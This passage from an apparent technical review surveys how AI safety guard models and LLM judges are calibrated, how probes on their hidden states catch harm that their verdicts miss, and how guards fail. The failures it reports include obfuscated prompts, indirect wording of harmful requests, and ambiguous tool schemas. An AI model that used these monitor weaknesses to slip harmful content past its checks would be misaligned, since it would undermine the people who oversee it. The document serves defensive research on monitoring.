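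Calibrating on data that matched the test data helped even more when general-purpose models acted as moderators. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) pooled about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, fitted one temperature per model on half of them and tested it on the other half. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 for all six models. The best temperatures were all above 1, ranging from 2.7 to 9.0, which means all six models had been overconfident.

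Better calibration did not make these models better moderators. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and temperature scaling cannot change that. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest ECEs before scaling, 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful items. Average ECE can also hide poor calibration on one kind of content. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. The confidence ratings that the models generated, from 1 to 10, were better calibrated than their unscaled output probabilities, but the output probabilities were better at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be right.

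### Comparisons from 2026

Hu also ran four dedicated guards on the same items: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Aegis and Google's ShieldGemma. On benchmarks that did not overlap with their known training data, the guards had an average ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. All four had false alarm rates below the general-purpose average of 33%. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%.

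A broader comparison from September 2026 includes Qwen3Guard and a new guard, LLaDA-Guard, which Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Safety Reconstructed*. Most guards learn to predict a label from a text, but LLaDA-Guard predicts the text from a label. It builds on a masked diffusion model, a type of language model that learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right.

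LLaDA-Guard hides 15% of a message's tokens and computes the probability of the hidden tokens, first with the label "unsafe" and then with the label "safe". The output score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability. Lek and colleagues average over three random choices of hidden tokens for each label, so a verdict takes six reconstructions, while an ordinary guard scores its label in a single pass.

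In a comparison of 13 guards on seven benchmarks, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), 0.0875, followed by Llama Guard 3 (0.0951) and WildGuard (0.1091). Llama Guard 4 had 0.1274 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard 0.1384. LLaDA-Guard came first on only one benchmark, but its average was lowest because its calibration was more consistent. Its worst ECE was 0.16, while Qwen3Guard reached 0.27 on OpenAI's benchmark and 0.24 on a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito.

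ECE can be the same whether a guard's confidence is slightly off on many verdicts or far off on a few. Lek and colleagues therefore also measured the share of all items on which each guard was wrong with more than 90% confidence. Reviewing only uncertain verdicts would miss these errors. LLaDA-Guard had both a low ECE and a low rate of these errors, while Qwen3Guard's rate of them was substantially higher.

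Llama Guard 4 stands out for its high average surprise, a measure that also penalizes confident errors severely. It averaged 1.69 in natural-log units, compared with 0.48 for Qwen3Guard and 0.33 for LLaDA-Guard. Answering 50% every time would give 0.69. Llama Guard 4's verdicts were right far more often than coin flips would be, but its confident errors made its probabilities score worse than a constant 50%. Its ECE does not reflect this problem, since it was lower than Qwen3Guard's.

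Better ranking did not mean better calibration. Qwen3Guard ranked items best, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 94.1 out of 100, compared with 92.7 for LLaDA-Guard. Like AUROC, this measure needs no threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, though, LLaDA-Guard had the higher F1, 84.9 against 82.8.

Lek and colleagues also had LLaDA-Guard predict the label token directly, as an ordinary guard does. With the same weights, the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over five benchmarks, fell from 0.916 to 0.889. A model can thus contain information about harm that is detectable with one way of reading its output but not with another, though here the training had favored reconstruction.

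Another test also found that prompts influence verdicts on replies. The researchers attached the same 250 safe replies to safe prompts and to unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts raised the share of replies labeled unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The increase was close to zero for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and replies.

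Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 13.9% for Llama Guard 3 on both OpenAI's benchmark and XSTest, while Lek and colleagues measured 7.1% and 7.7%. Differences in method evidently matter as much as differences between guards, so only comparisons within one study are safe. The lower ECEs in Lek and colleagues' study therefore do not show that guards have improved since 2024.

### Good ranking behind a misplaced threshold

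A guard's verdict can leave out most of the information in its score when the guard is used outside the field it was built for. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran guards on cases from 20 regulatory domains, including data protection, health privacy, finance and platform policies. A typical question is whether a company broke a rule by keeping personal data for 400 days when the limit was 90. Guards learn to detect things like violence and hate speech, and that training doesn't teach them where to draw the line between compliance and violation in such a case.

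The guards rarely flagged anything. Recall was between 0.08 and 0.22, so F1 was very low. Sadhu and colleagues then moved each guard's threshold using labeled cases from the same domain, without changing the guard itself. They did this once with ten pairs of compliant and violating cases, and once with all the labeled cases outside the test set.

| Guard | AUROC | F1, own threshold | F1, ten pairs | F1, all labeled cases |
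|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
| HarmBench classifier (7B) | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 |

The paper's summary gives Qwen3Guard's score with ten pairs as 0.804, but its detailed breakdown lists 0.766 for ten pairs and 0.804 for the full data. Either way, Qwen3Guard's ranking was already good, and its low F1 came from the threshold.

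The gains for Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier mean less than they seem to. Half of the cases are violations, so a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. Both guards stayed below that even with all the labeled cases, because they ranked too many compliant cases above violations. To catch 95% of violations, Llama Guard 3 would have to flag 77% of compliant cases, compared with 40% for Qwen3Guard.

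Ten pairs can also be too few. Sadhu and colleagues included a general-purpose judge model with 8 billion parameters, and fitting its threshold to ten pairs lowered its F1 from 0.831 to 0.748. Fitting it to the full data gave 0.817, still below the F1 at the model's own threshold.

The choice of threshold can distort comparisons between internal probes and model outputs. Sadhu and colleagues also built a probe that reads the hidden states of a small Llama model. Its F1 was 0.897, which was 0.74 higher than that of Qwen3Guard's verdicts, but most of this lead came from the thresholds. When both detectors had thresholds fitted to the same data, the lead was 0.09. In AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, it was 0.044.

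A high AUROC on this task also doesn't prove that a detector understands the regulations. A model that only counts words reached 0.896, almost as high as Qwen3Guard, and removing the rule from the case hardly affected detection.

### Estimating a guard's errors from the outside

All the corrections so far need the guard's logits, which commercial guards often don't provide. Privacy rules may also forbid staff to read the messages, so the operator cannot label examples from real traffic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) addresses both problems with a second model, called a correctness model, which uses the message and the guard's verdict to estimate whether the verdict is right. It learns to do this from public datasets with known labels.

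The researchers collected 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless messages and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. They trained each correctness model on 12 datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this until every dataset had served as the test. The guards were Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 billion parameters), Qwen3Guard (8 billion) and GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20 billion). Their verdicts were correct in 58%, 68% and 69% of cases, respectively.

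The best correctness models were versions of GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples in the prompt. They correctly judged whether a verdict was right in 84.0% of cases for Granite Guardian, 78.9% for Qwen3Guard and 82.7% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task, was more accurate than trusting every verdict by 15, 8 and 7 percentage points, respectively. A small neural network given only a numerical summary of the message gained 14 points for Granite Guardian, but only 3 and 1 for the other two.

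With only two possible labels, judging whether a verdict is right amounts to choosing the right label. GPT-5.4 was therefore in effect classifying the messages itself, and much of its advantage over Granite Guardian may come from its far larger size. CorrectGuard doesn't measure the guard's own uncertainty, so it needs no access to the guard. This makes it a useful baseline for probes that predict a guard's errors. If a model that is given only the text and the verdict predicts those errors as well as a probe does, the probe's success isn't evidence that the guard's hidden states contain special information.

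The correctness models' probabilities were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar datasets, except that GPT-5.4 gave only yes-or-no answers and so had no probabilities to assess. The lowest ECE was 0.206, for Phi-4 on GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts, where its AUROC was 0.78. The scores were more useful for ranking verdicts. For each guard, Faulkner and colleagues sorted the verdicts from most to least trustworthy and kept as many as they could without exceeding a chosen error rate. With the best correctness model for each guard, they could keep 24% to 36% of verdicts at an error rate of 10%, and 37.5% to 52% at 15%. Keeping every verdict would have given error rates of 33% to 44%. They set these cutoffs using the correct answers for the test data. An operator who cannot label real traffic cannot set cutoffs this way, and the scores are too poorly calibrated to estimate the error rate from them.

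## Do guard models represent harm that their verdicts miss?

When a guard labels a harmful message "safe", its hidden states may still differ from those for harmless messages in a way that a linear probe can detect but the output score doesn't reflect. If so, a new readout of the same hidden states may be enough to catch the harm. Otherwise, the guard needs retraining or a stronger base model. Two studies from September 2026 looked for such differences directly, one in records of agents using tools and the other in obfuscated prompts.

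### Unsafe tool calls

Agents act by calling tools, such as a function that sends an email or logs in to an account. Each tool has a schema that lists and describes its inputs. Jiao and Anderson separate two kinds of evidence that an agent did something unsafe: harmful content, which is visible in a message or an action, and unsafe tool use, which depends on how a call relates to the tool, the user's permission or the source of the instruction. For example, if a user asks an agent to review an invoice and the agent pays it, the company and amount may be right, and the payment is unsafe only because nobody authorized it.

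The 180 pairs of agent records used to isolate unsafe tool use come from TraceSafe, a benchmark that makes unsafe records by altering safe ones. In each pair, the messages and the final tool call are identical byte for byte, and only the schema of the called tool differs. In one pair, the agent logs in to Twitter with the user's password. The safe record's login tool has inputs named "username" and "password", each with a description. In the unsafe record, the inputs are named "u" and "p" and have no descriptions, so the schema no longer shows which one takes the password. Ninety pairs have ambiguous inputs like these, and in the other ninety the unsafe record's schema lacks information about types and default values. The edits only remove information, so the unsafe records contain no harmful wording that could identify them as unsafe.

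The 258 harmful-content pairs come from HAICOSYSTEM, a collection of simulated agent sessions with risk scores. Each pair has a safe and an unsafe record with the same scenario, tools and user. In one pair, the user asks how to modify a commercial drone for aggressive use, and the agent refuses in the safe record and complies in the unsafe one. The records in a pair cannot match word for word, but they are nearly equal in length, and the median vocabulary overlap across pairs is 0.59.

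The study tested Qwen3Guard (4 billion parameters), Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and AgentDoG (4 billion), which its developers trained specifically on agent records. For each pair of safe and unsafe records, the researchers checked whether the unsafe one had the higher output score. Guessing would get half of the pairs right. On harmful content, all three guards ranked more than 70% of the pairs correctly. On unsafe tool use, all three were at or below chance.

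Jiao and Anderson then looked for the same distinction in the hidden states. At each layer $l$, they took the hidden state of the last token, subtracted the safe record's state from the unsafe record's, and added up these differences over many pairs. Scaling the sum to length one gives a direction, and multiplying a new record's hidden state by this direction gives its score:

$$v_l = \frac{\sum_i \left[ h_l(\tau_i^+) - h_l(\tau_i^-) \right]}{\left\lVert \sum_i \left[ h_l(\tau_i^+) - h_l(\tau_i^-) \right] \right\rVert}, \qquad s_l(\tau) = v_l \cdot h_l(\tau)$$

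Here $\tau_i^+$ and $\tau_i^-$ are the unsafe and safe records of pair $i$. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and two pairs had the differences (3, 1) and (1, −1). These differences add up to (4, 0), so the direction is (1, 0). If a third pair has the states (2, 5) for the unsafe record and (1, 7) for the safe one, their scores are 2 and 1, so the unsafe record correctly scores higher.

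The researchers estimated the direction "out of fold", meaning that they never ranked a pair using a direction estimated from that pair. They divided the pairs into five groups, estimated the direction from four of them and ranked the pairs in the fifth, repeating this until they had ranked every group.

The direction correctly ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs inside the guards and up to 98% inside the general-purpose models Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best layer, but choosing the best of about 30 layers would raise chance-level results on 180 pairs to only roughly 58%.

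To test whether the direction merely detects that some schema has lost information, the researchers built a control record in which they moved the edit to a tool the agent never called, matching the schema's length and place in the list. At the best layer of Qwen3-4B, the direction ranked the unsafe record above the safe one in 98.1% of pairs and above the control in 95.6%. It ranked the control above the safe record in only 54.4%. The direction therefore responds to missing information almost only when the agent calls the affected tool.

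The hidden states evidently distinguish a well-described call from a poorly described one, but it is less clear that they represent harm. TraceSafe's labels name a hazard, and nobody reran the agents to see whether the vaguer schema led to any damage. A missing type or description also doesn't obviously violate the content policies that Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 enforce, so "safe" may be the right answer under those policies. AgentDoG's failure is more significant because it was built to assess agents' actions. The distinction is at least as clear in models without guard training, so it probably comes from general training on text and code rather than from guard training.

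The comparison also favors the direction in one respect, because labeled pairs with the same two kinds of edit determined which way it points. The output scores were not adjusted this way. Reversing the sign of an output score that is consistently below chance would bring it above chance, but reversing a score at chance would leave it at chance.

The chance-level results apply only to these two kinds of edit. On TraceSafe's test records, which cover all twelve of its attack types, Qwen3Guard flagged fewer than 1% of unsafe records, and its verdicts had a macro-F1 of 34.7 out of 100. When Jiao and Anderson fitted Qwen3Guard's threshold to labeled TraceSafe records, macro-F1 rose to 64.9, compared with about 50 for random guessing. The output score therefore contains some information about many other unsafe tool calls, and much of the failure comes from the threshold.

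### Where the tool-use signal is, and why the output misses it

The tool-use signal is strongest in the middle layers and weakens toward the last layer, from which the guard computes its output. Jiao and Anderson trained a probe on six agent-safety benchmarks for their detector, TACIT, and the probe's performance follows a similar pattern. On Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, its macro-F1 on validation data peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 and was 79.0 at the final layer. The drop is small, so most of the usable information in this model is still present at the final layer.

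A more likely reason the guards fail is the direction of their output weights. Moving the final hidden state at right angles to that direction doesn't change the output score. Jiao and Anderson measured the angles using the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. In all three guards, the output direction's cosine was much larger than that with the direction for harmful content, but barely larger with the direction for unsafe tool use. Jiao and Anderson call this a geometric description and not a causal explanation, because the two sets of pairs differ in construction and difficulty.

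The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use are also nearly at right angles through most layers of the two general-purpose models. Two noisy estimates would look unrelated even if the underlying directions were the same, so the researchers split the pairs for each risk into halves and estimated the direction from each half. The two estimates had cosines of 0.81 in Qwen3-4B and 0.87 in Llama-3.1-8B, so both directions are stable. In all three guards, a direction that ranked pairs well for one risk did worse on the other.

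That drop could come from differences between TraceSafe and HAICOSYSTEM, so the researchers also tested both risks on a single benchmark, ATBench. They removed the direction that separates all unsafe records from safe ones, then fitted a readout for each risk to what was left. Each readout had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on its own risk and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other.

The low figures are less informative than they look. If the removed direction is a difference between averages, as in the main analysis, removing it forces what remains of the two risks to point in opposite directions, because their weighted sum must be zero. Each readout will then tend to rank the other risk backwards. The figures of 0.75 to 0.78 still show that the two risks differ consistently within one benchmark, so a guard trained only on harmful content cannot be expected to cover unsafe tool use, even if its hidden states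 would support both.

### Obfuscated prompts

Guard models often miss harmful requests in obfuscated text. A low block rate does not show whether a guard's hidden states represented the harmful meaning. If they did, more training on verdicts might fix the problem; otherwise, it is less likely to help. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two cases in Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion).

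They used 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, and obfuscated all of them in 19 ways, called conditions. At each of 32 layers and two token positions, they trained a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts in plain text, then applied it to the obfuscated prompts without retraining. The probe could therefore succeed only if something it learned from plain text was still present after obfuscation, whereas a probe trained on obfuscated text could have used any feature that happened to differ between the harmful and harmless sets.

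The researchers took the verdict from the logits of the two label tokens. One guard outputs other tokens before its label, and in an early version they measured its logits one position too soon. They got a block rate of zero, although that guard blocks almost everything.

Combining the probe's result with the verdict gives four outcomes for a harmful prompt:

| | Verdict "unsafe" | Verdict "safe" |
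|---|---|---|
| Probe detects harmful content | Blocked on content | Decoded but not blocked |
| Probe does not detect it | Blocked without decoding | Never decoded |

The "decoded but not blocked" prompts are the ones that would support the idea of a guard representing harm and still answering "safe".

A negative probe result is not enough to classify a prompt as "never decoded", because the guard may represent the content at another layer or position, across several tokens at once, or in a form that no linear probe can detect. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether the probe measures anything in each condition. If it failed that test, they recorded the condition as "unmeasured" and assigned none of its prompts to the four outcomes. The guards missed nearly everything in most conditions. Llama Guard 3 blocked at most 2 of 100 harmful prompts in 14 conditions, and WildGuard blocked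 none in 15. The study cannot determine whether their hidden states contained the harmful content in those cases.

The number of measurable conditions depended heavily on the strictness of the test:

| Test, each added to those above it | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation test | 17 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Length-matched permutation | 6 | 7 |
| Control floor | 4 | 4 |
| Item-level holdout | 3 | 4 |

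An ordinary permutation test shuffles the labels "harmful" and "harmless" many times and checks whether the probe's AUROC is higher than shuffled labels usually produce. The researchers compared the highest AUROC among the 64 combinations of layer and position with the highest from each shuffle, so choosing the best combination did not bias the test.

Prompt length explains much of what passed this test. The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, so length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.65. Obfuscation preserves that difference, and a probe can use it without any information about what the prompts mean. The length-matched test shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length, so the shuffled data keep the relationship between length and label.

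To set the control floor, Zhang and colleagues asked each guard's general-purpose base model to rewrite the obfuscated text in plain form. Llama-3.1-8B never succeeded in 12 of the conditions, and Mistral-7B never succeeded in 14. If the guards cannot decode these either, any AUROC above 0.5 there must come from something other than content. The floor is the average AUROC on these conditions plus two standard deviations, and the other conditions had to exceed it. Only seven conditions were readable for Llama-3.1-8B and five for Mistral-7B, so at least 10 of Llama Guard 3's original 17 positives and 7 of WildGuard's 12 were false.

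The most striking early result appears to have been a false positive. In one condition, the probe indicated that Llama Guard 3 decoded 77 of 100 harmful prompts, but the model blocked none of them. Llama-3.1-8B could not recover any of the prompts in that condition. The researchers warn that a high apparent decoding rate with a block rate of zero is typical of a false positive and also looks like the most publishable finding.

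The obfuscated prompts were versions of the same 200 prompts the probe was trained on, so it could recognize a particular prompt without detecting harm in general. To test for this, the researchers ran a stricter version with an item-level holdout. They trained the probe on half of the plain prompts and tested it on obfuscated versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845, compared with 0.935 for a probe tested on unseen plain prompts at the same layer and position. One of Llama Guard 3's conditions dropped to 0.706, just under the floor of 0.707, so it counts as unmeasured.

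A separate check on the verdicts removed one more condition for WildGuard, leaving three for each guard. Each obfuscated prompt came with a short sentence announcing the obfuscation, and a guard might react to that sentence. In the removed condition, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain-text prompts that came with the sentence, but only 25 of 100 obfuscated harmful prompts, so it was unclear from its verdicts whether it was responding to content.

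Only one condition showed a clear effect for both guards. Of 100 harmful prompts, a probe on Llama Guard 3 detected harm in an average of 8.1 that the guard did not block, with a range of 2 to 16 across the random splits. For WildGuard, the average was 6.8, with a range of 2 to 14. Without the holdout, the figures would have been 17 for Llama Guard 3 and 23 for WildGuard.

Even these rates may be too high, because the rule for counting a prompt as decoded allows many false positives. A prompt counts if its probe score exceeds those of 75% of the harmless prompts in the same condition, so a quarter of the harmless prompts count too. In this condition, Llama Guard 3 let 17 harmful prompts through and WildGuard let through 29. If the probe scored these no higher than harmless prompts, about 4 of Llama Guard 3's and 7 of WildGuard's would still count as decoded. WildGuard's decoded count was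 6.8, which is no higher than that. Llama Guard 3's was 8.1, about twice as high, but its range includes 4. Zhang and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because a probe that cannot rely on memory will miss some prompts that should count, which is reasonable but doesn't remove the false positives.

The opposite outcome, blocking without decoding, occurred in at most 1 of 100 prompts in the conditions that passed every test, so there is little sign that these guards simply react to the appearance of obfuscated text. However, that figure comes from a probe without the holdout and with a more lenient rule for decoding, both of which lower it.

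Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Jiao and Anderson changed the hidden states to see whether the verdict would change too. Both studies are therefore correlational and show only that the information is decodable.

### Probes that predict a guard's errors

Unusual tool schemas and obfuscated prompts are a small part of most guards' inputs. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) studied ordinary prompts and replies from two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They trained probes to predict whether a guard's verdict was wrong, and reversed the verdict when the estimated chance of error was above 50%.

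Each guard had one probe for its "safe" verdicts and another for its "unsafe" ones. Different features may predict the two possible errors, which are missing harm in a "safe" verdict and blocking something harmless in an "unsafe" one. Two probes were more accurate than a single shared probe in all 60 comparisons.

The researchers trained a second set of probes on the guard's output score alone, using the same labels and procedure. Access to labels therefore cannot explain any advantage of the hidden state over the score. The work on tool calls and obfuscation lacks this comparison. The table shows how often the final verdict agreed with the reference labels and how many of the unsafe items the guard had passed were caught.

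| Guard and dataset | Agreement: guard alone | With score probe | With hidden-state probe | Missed items caught: score probe | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% | 87.6% | 92.6% | 22% | 70% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% | 90.4% | 93.2% | 6% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% | 92.3% | 94.3% | 10% | 35% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 3% | 29% |

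Fitting the score to labels hardly improved the verdicts. Most of the missed items had confident "safe" verdicts, and the score barely separated them from items that really were safe. A probe on the hidden state at the token where the guard decides did separate many of them. For every guard and dataset, the probe caught at least 21.6 percentage points more of the missed items than a classifier that only counted words and short letter sequences. This is better evidence of a gap between hidden states and outputs than the obfuscation study, because it concerns ordinary messages and the gap is large.

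The improvement came with more false alarms in one of the four cases in the table. For Llama Guard 3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, the share of safe items blocked rose from 4.9% to 8.0%. In the other three cases, it fell.

An error here is a verdict that differs from the reference label, which GPT-5-Nano assigned by applying a written safety policy. The probes learned from these labels, which don't always match human judgment. When Sandoval and Topcu used the datasets' human labels as the reference, the probes still helped both guards on PKU-SafeRLHF. On WildGuardMix, the probes lowered agreement with the human labels from 95.0% to 94.6% for Llama Guard 3 and from 98.7% to 95.7% for WildGuard, whose training data came from the same source. Many of WildGuard's supposed errors on that dataset were verdicts that matched the human labels but not GPT-5-Nano's.

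The researchers argue that a guard inherits many features from its general-purpose base model and that safety training teaches it to use only some of them. They don't claim that the guards recognized their own mistakes. A test with an added rule fits their explanation. The rule counted an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply itself contained nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 had not been trained on this rule, and its recall on such cases in PKU-SafeRLHF was about 12 points lower than on familiar violations. With the probe, the gap shrank to less than 2 points, so the features needed to apply the rule were available in the hidden states.

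Faulkner and colleagues showed that models can predict a guard's errors from only the message and the verdict, without access to the guard's hidden states. These models are much stronger baselines than the n-gram classifier in Sandoval and Topcu's study, but nobody has compared them with hidden-state probes on the same data.

### Changing the hidden states

Testing whether a direction influences the verdict requires altering that direction. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* with three general-purpose models that accept images and text. The models were not guards, but their instructions were to classify each combination of image and prompt as safe or unsafe.

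The test items were pairs in which one small change reverses the right answer. With a picture of a power socket, for example, "Can I plug my computer in here?" is safe and "Can I plug my finger in here?" is not. There were 57 pairs with a changed word and 60 with a changed image. The researchers ran the model on the unsafe version, replaced one hidden state with its counterpart from the safe version, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They measured the effect as

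$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}{P_{\text{safe}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of the answer "safe". If it is 0.1 for the unsafe version, 0.9 for the safe version and 0.7 after the replacement, $R$ is 0.75, meaning that the replacement produced three quarters of the full change.

In early layers, replacing the state at the changed word had almost the full effect, while replacing the state at the last token had almost none. In later layers, this reversed. For changed words, the average effect at the last token first exceeded one half at layer 45 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, layer 19 of 28 in InternVL3-8B and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Adding a direction estimated from other pairs had a similar effect at about the same depth, so many examples share part of what determines the verdict.

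The researchers estimated that direction from the correct labels of other pairs and used it to score every item, including those the models misclassified. At the layers where replacement became effective, it predicted the model's own verdict with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. At the last layer, it predicted the correct label with an AUROC of only 0.75 to 0.94. When a model was wrong, the direction's score usually matched the wrong verdict. If the model had reached the right judgment and then failed to report it, one would expect the score to match the correct label instead.

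This doesn't rule out a correct judgment elsewhere in the model. The last token's state in late layers largely determines the verdict, so a close match between them is expected. The replacement experiments used only pairs that the model had classified correctly, so they can't show what happens when it makes a mistake.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested an actual guard model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, on 647 harmful requests rewritten at three levels of explicitness without changing their aim. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.85, so indirect wording made it worse at ranking harmful requests above harmless prompts, as well as moving more harmful requests below the threshold.

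If Qwen3Guard still represented the harm in indirect requests, a direction for harm in its hidden states should catch some that its output misses. Karne estimated such a direction from the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. At the same false-alarm rate, the direction caught 13% of the indirect requests that the chatbot Gemma-4-31B was willing to answer, while the output caught 26%. Among those that the chatbot refused, the direction caught 40% and the output 55%. A probe trained on indirect requests might do better, but this simple readout gives no evidence that Qwen3Guard represents harm its output misses.

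Karne then computed the average shift in hidden states from indirect to blunt versions of the same requests, and added it to the hidden states of other indirect requests without changing their text. Adding half of the shift raised the share flagged from 26% to 91%, and adding all of it raised the share to 100%. Adding a random vector of the same length left the share between 26% and 28%. Most of the shift's effect did not depend on the direction for harm. After Karne removed the component along that direction, adding all of the remaining shift still raised the share to 85%, and a shift computed entirely from harmless requests raised it to 96%. In Qwen3Guard, a representation of how bluntly a request is worded can therefore determine the verdict even when the request stays the same. Karne tested only one guard this way and cautions that removing a single direction may leave other information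 about harm in place.

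## Do judge models hold better judgments than the verdicts they give?

On some benchmarks, judge models do worse than chance. Either they lack the information they need, or the information is in their hidden states and doesn't reach the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram tried to find out which, using 64 open-weight evaluators from 21 model families and 14 existing datasets. Fifty are judges that output a verdict, nine are reward models that output a single number for an answer, and five are very large judges used only for checks of scale.

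### Answers that look better than they are

Their main test is the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). To mislead judges, each of the 319 pairs in this part has one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't but looks more impressive. In many pairs, a weak model answered the instruction and a stronger writer answered a similar but different one. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared each pair in both orders, and Zeng and colleagues dropped the pairs that most of the eight verdicts got right, then checked the rest by hand. Judges' low scores on this benchmark partly reflect that selection. Experts agree on 94% of LLMBar's labels, so the right answers are rarely in dispute.

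Mukherjee and Sitaram ran 50 judges on these pairs, and the judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time. Many judges favor whichever answer comes first, so the researchers also averaged each judge's scores over both orders. Suppose a judge's score favors the first answer by 2.0 and, after a swap, favors the new first answer by 1.0. The average is (2.0 − 1.0) / 2, or 0.5 in favor of the original first answer. Averaging lowered accuracy to 45.6%. Position bias had kept accuracy close to 50% by adding errors in both directions, and removing it made the judges' preference for the wrong answer clearer. Of the 50 judges, 72% scored below chance, although their median accuracy on LLMBar's easy pairs was 89%.

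The researchers then trained two probes on each judge's hidden states at the token where it gives its verdict. The smaller one, the lens probe, uses the logit lens to compute an output score $\hat{v}_\ell$ at every layer $\ell$, as if that layer were the last, and combines these scores:

$$p = \sigma\left(b + \sum_\ell a_\ell \hat{v}_\ell\right)$$

For a judge with 40 layers, the smaller probe has only 40 weights $a_\ell$ and a constant $b$. The larger one, the hidden-state probe, takes the hidden state as input, compressed to the 48 numbers that capture most of its variation. Both probes average over the two answer orders, learn from human labels on one part of the benchmark, and predict the labels on the rest.

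The lens probe reached 75.8%, and the hidden-state probe reached 84.6%, 39 points above the averaged verdict. The lens probe beat the verdict for all 50 judges.

### How much of the gap is answer length?

Always choosing the shorter answer is right on 79.9% of these pairs. A probe trained on labels from the same benchmark could learn this rule without any information about which answer follows the instruction.

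To test for this, the researchers measured nine surface cues in each answer, including length, position, formatting and word choice. They used regression to subtract whatever these cues could predict, then trained the probes on what was left. The hidden-state probe fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, and the lens probe from 75.8% to 61.0%. With shuffled labels, the same procedure gave 50.7% and 50.0%, so the remaining signal does not come from the method. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the averaged verdict 48.2%.

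Length therefore explains much of the original gap, but about 20 points remain. Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge that the control covers only the nine measured cues.

The probe's access to labels also explains some of its lead. Reversing every verdict of a judge that is right 45.6% of the time would make it right 54.4% of the time, but one needs labels to know that the verdicts should be reversed. In a separate comparison on LLMBar, a readout of the final layer alone reached 58.2%, while the probe on all layers reached 73.8%. The other layers thus added about 16 points, though this comparison did not remove surface cues.

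### Results on eight benchmarks

The researchers repeated the measurement on seven more benchmarks of paired answers. The table shows the average accuracy of the 50 judges in percent. The length column gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on labeled pairs to pick the better answer using only the lengths of the two answers.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict | Averaged verdict | Lens probe | Hidden-state probe |
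|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench (easy) | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

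The lens probe beat the single verdict on all eight benchmarks, by 12 points on average. Judges from the same family are not independent evidence, so the researchers also treated each of the 21 families as one unit. The average gain was still 11 points, and it was positive in every family. HH-RLHF was the only benchmark where the results did not rule out a gain of zero.

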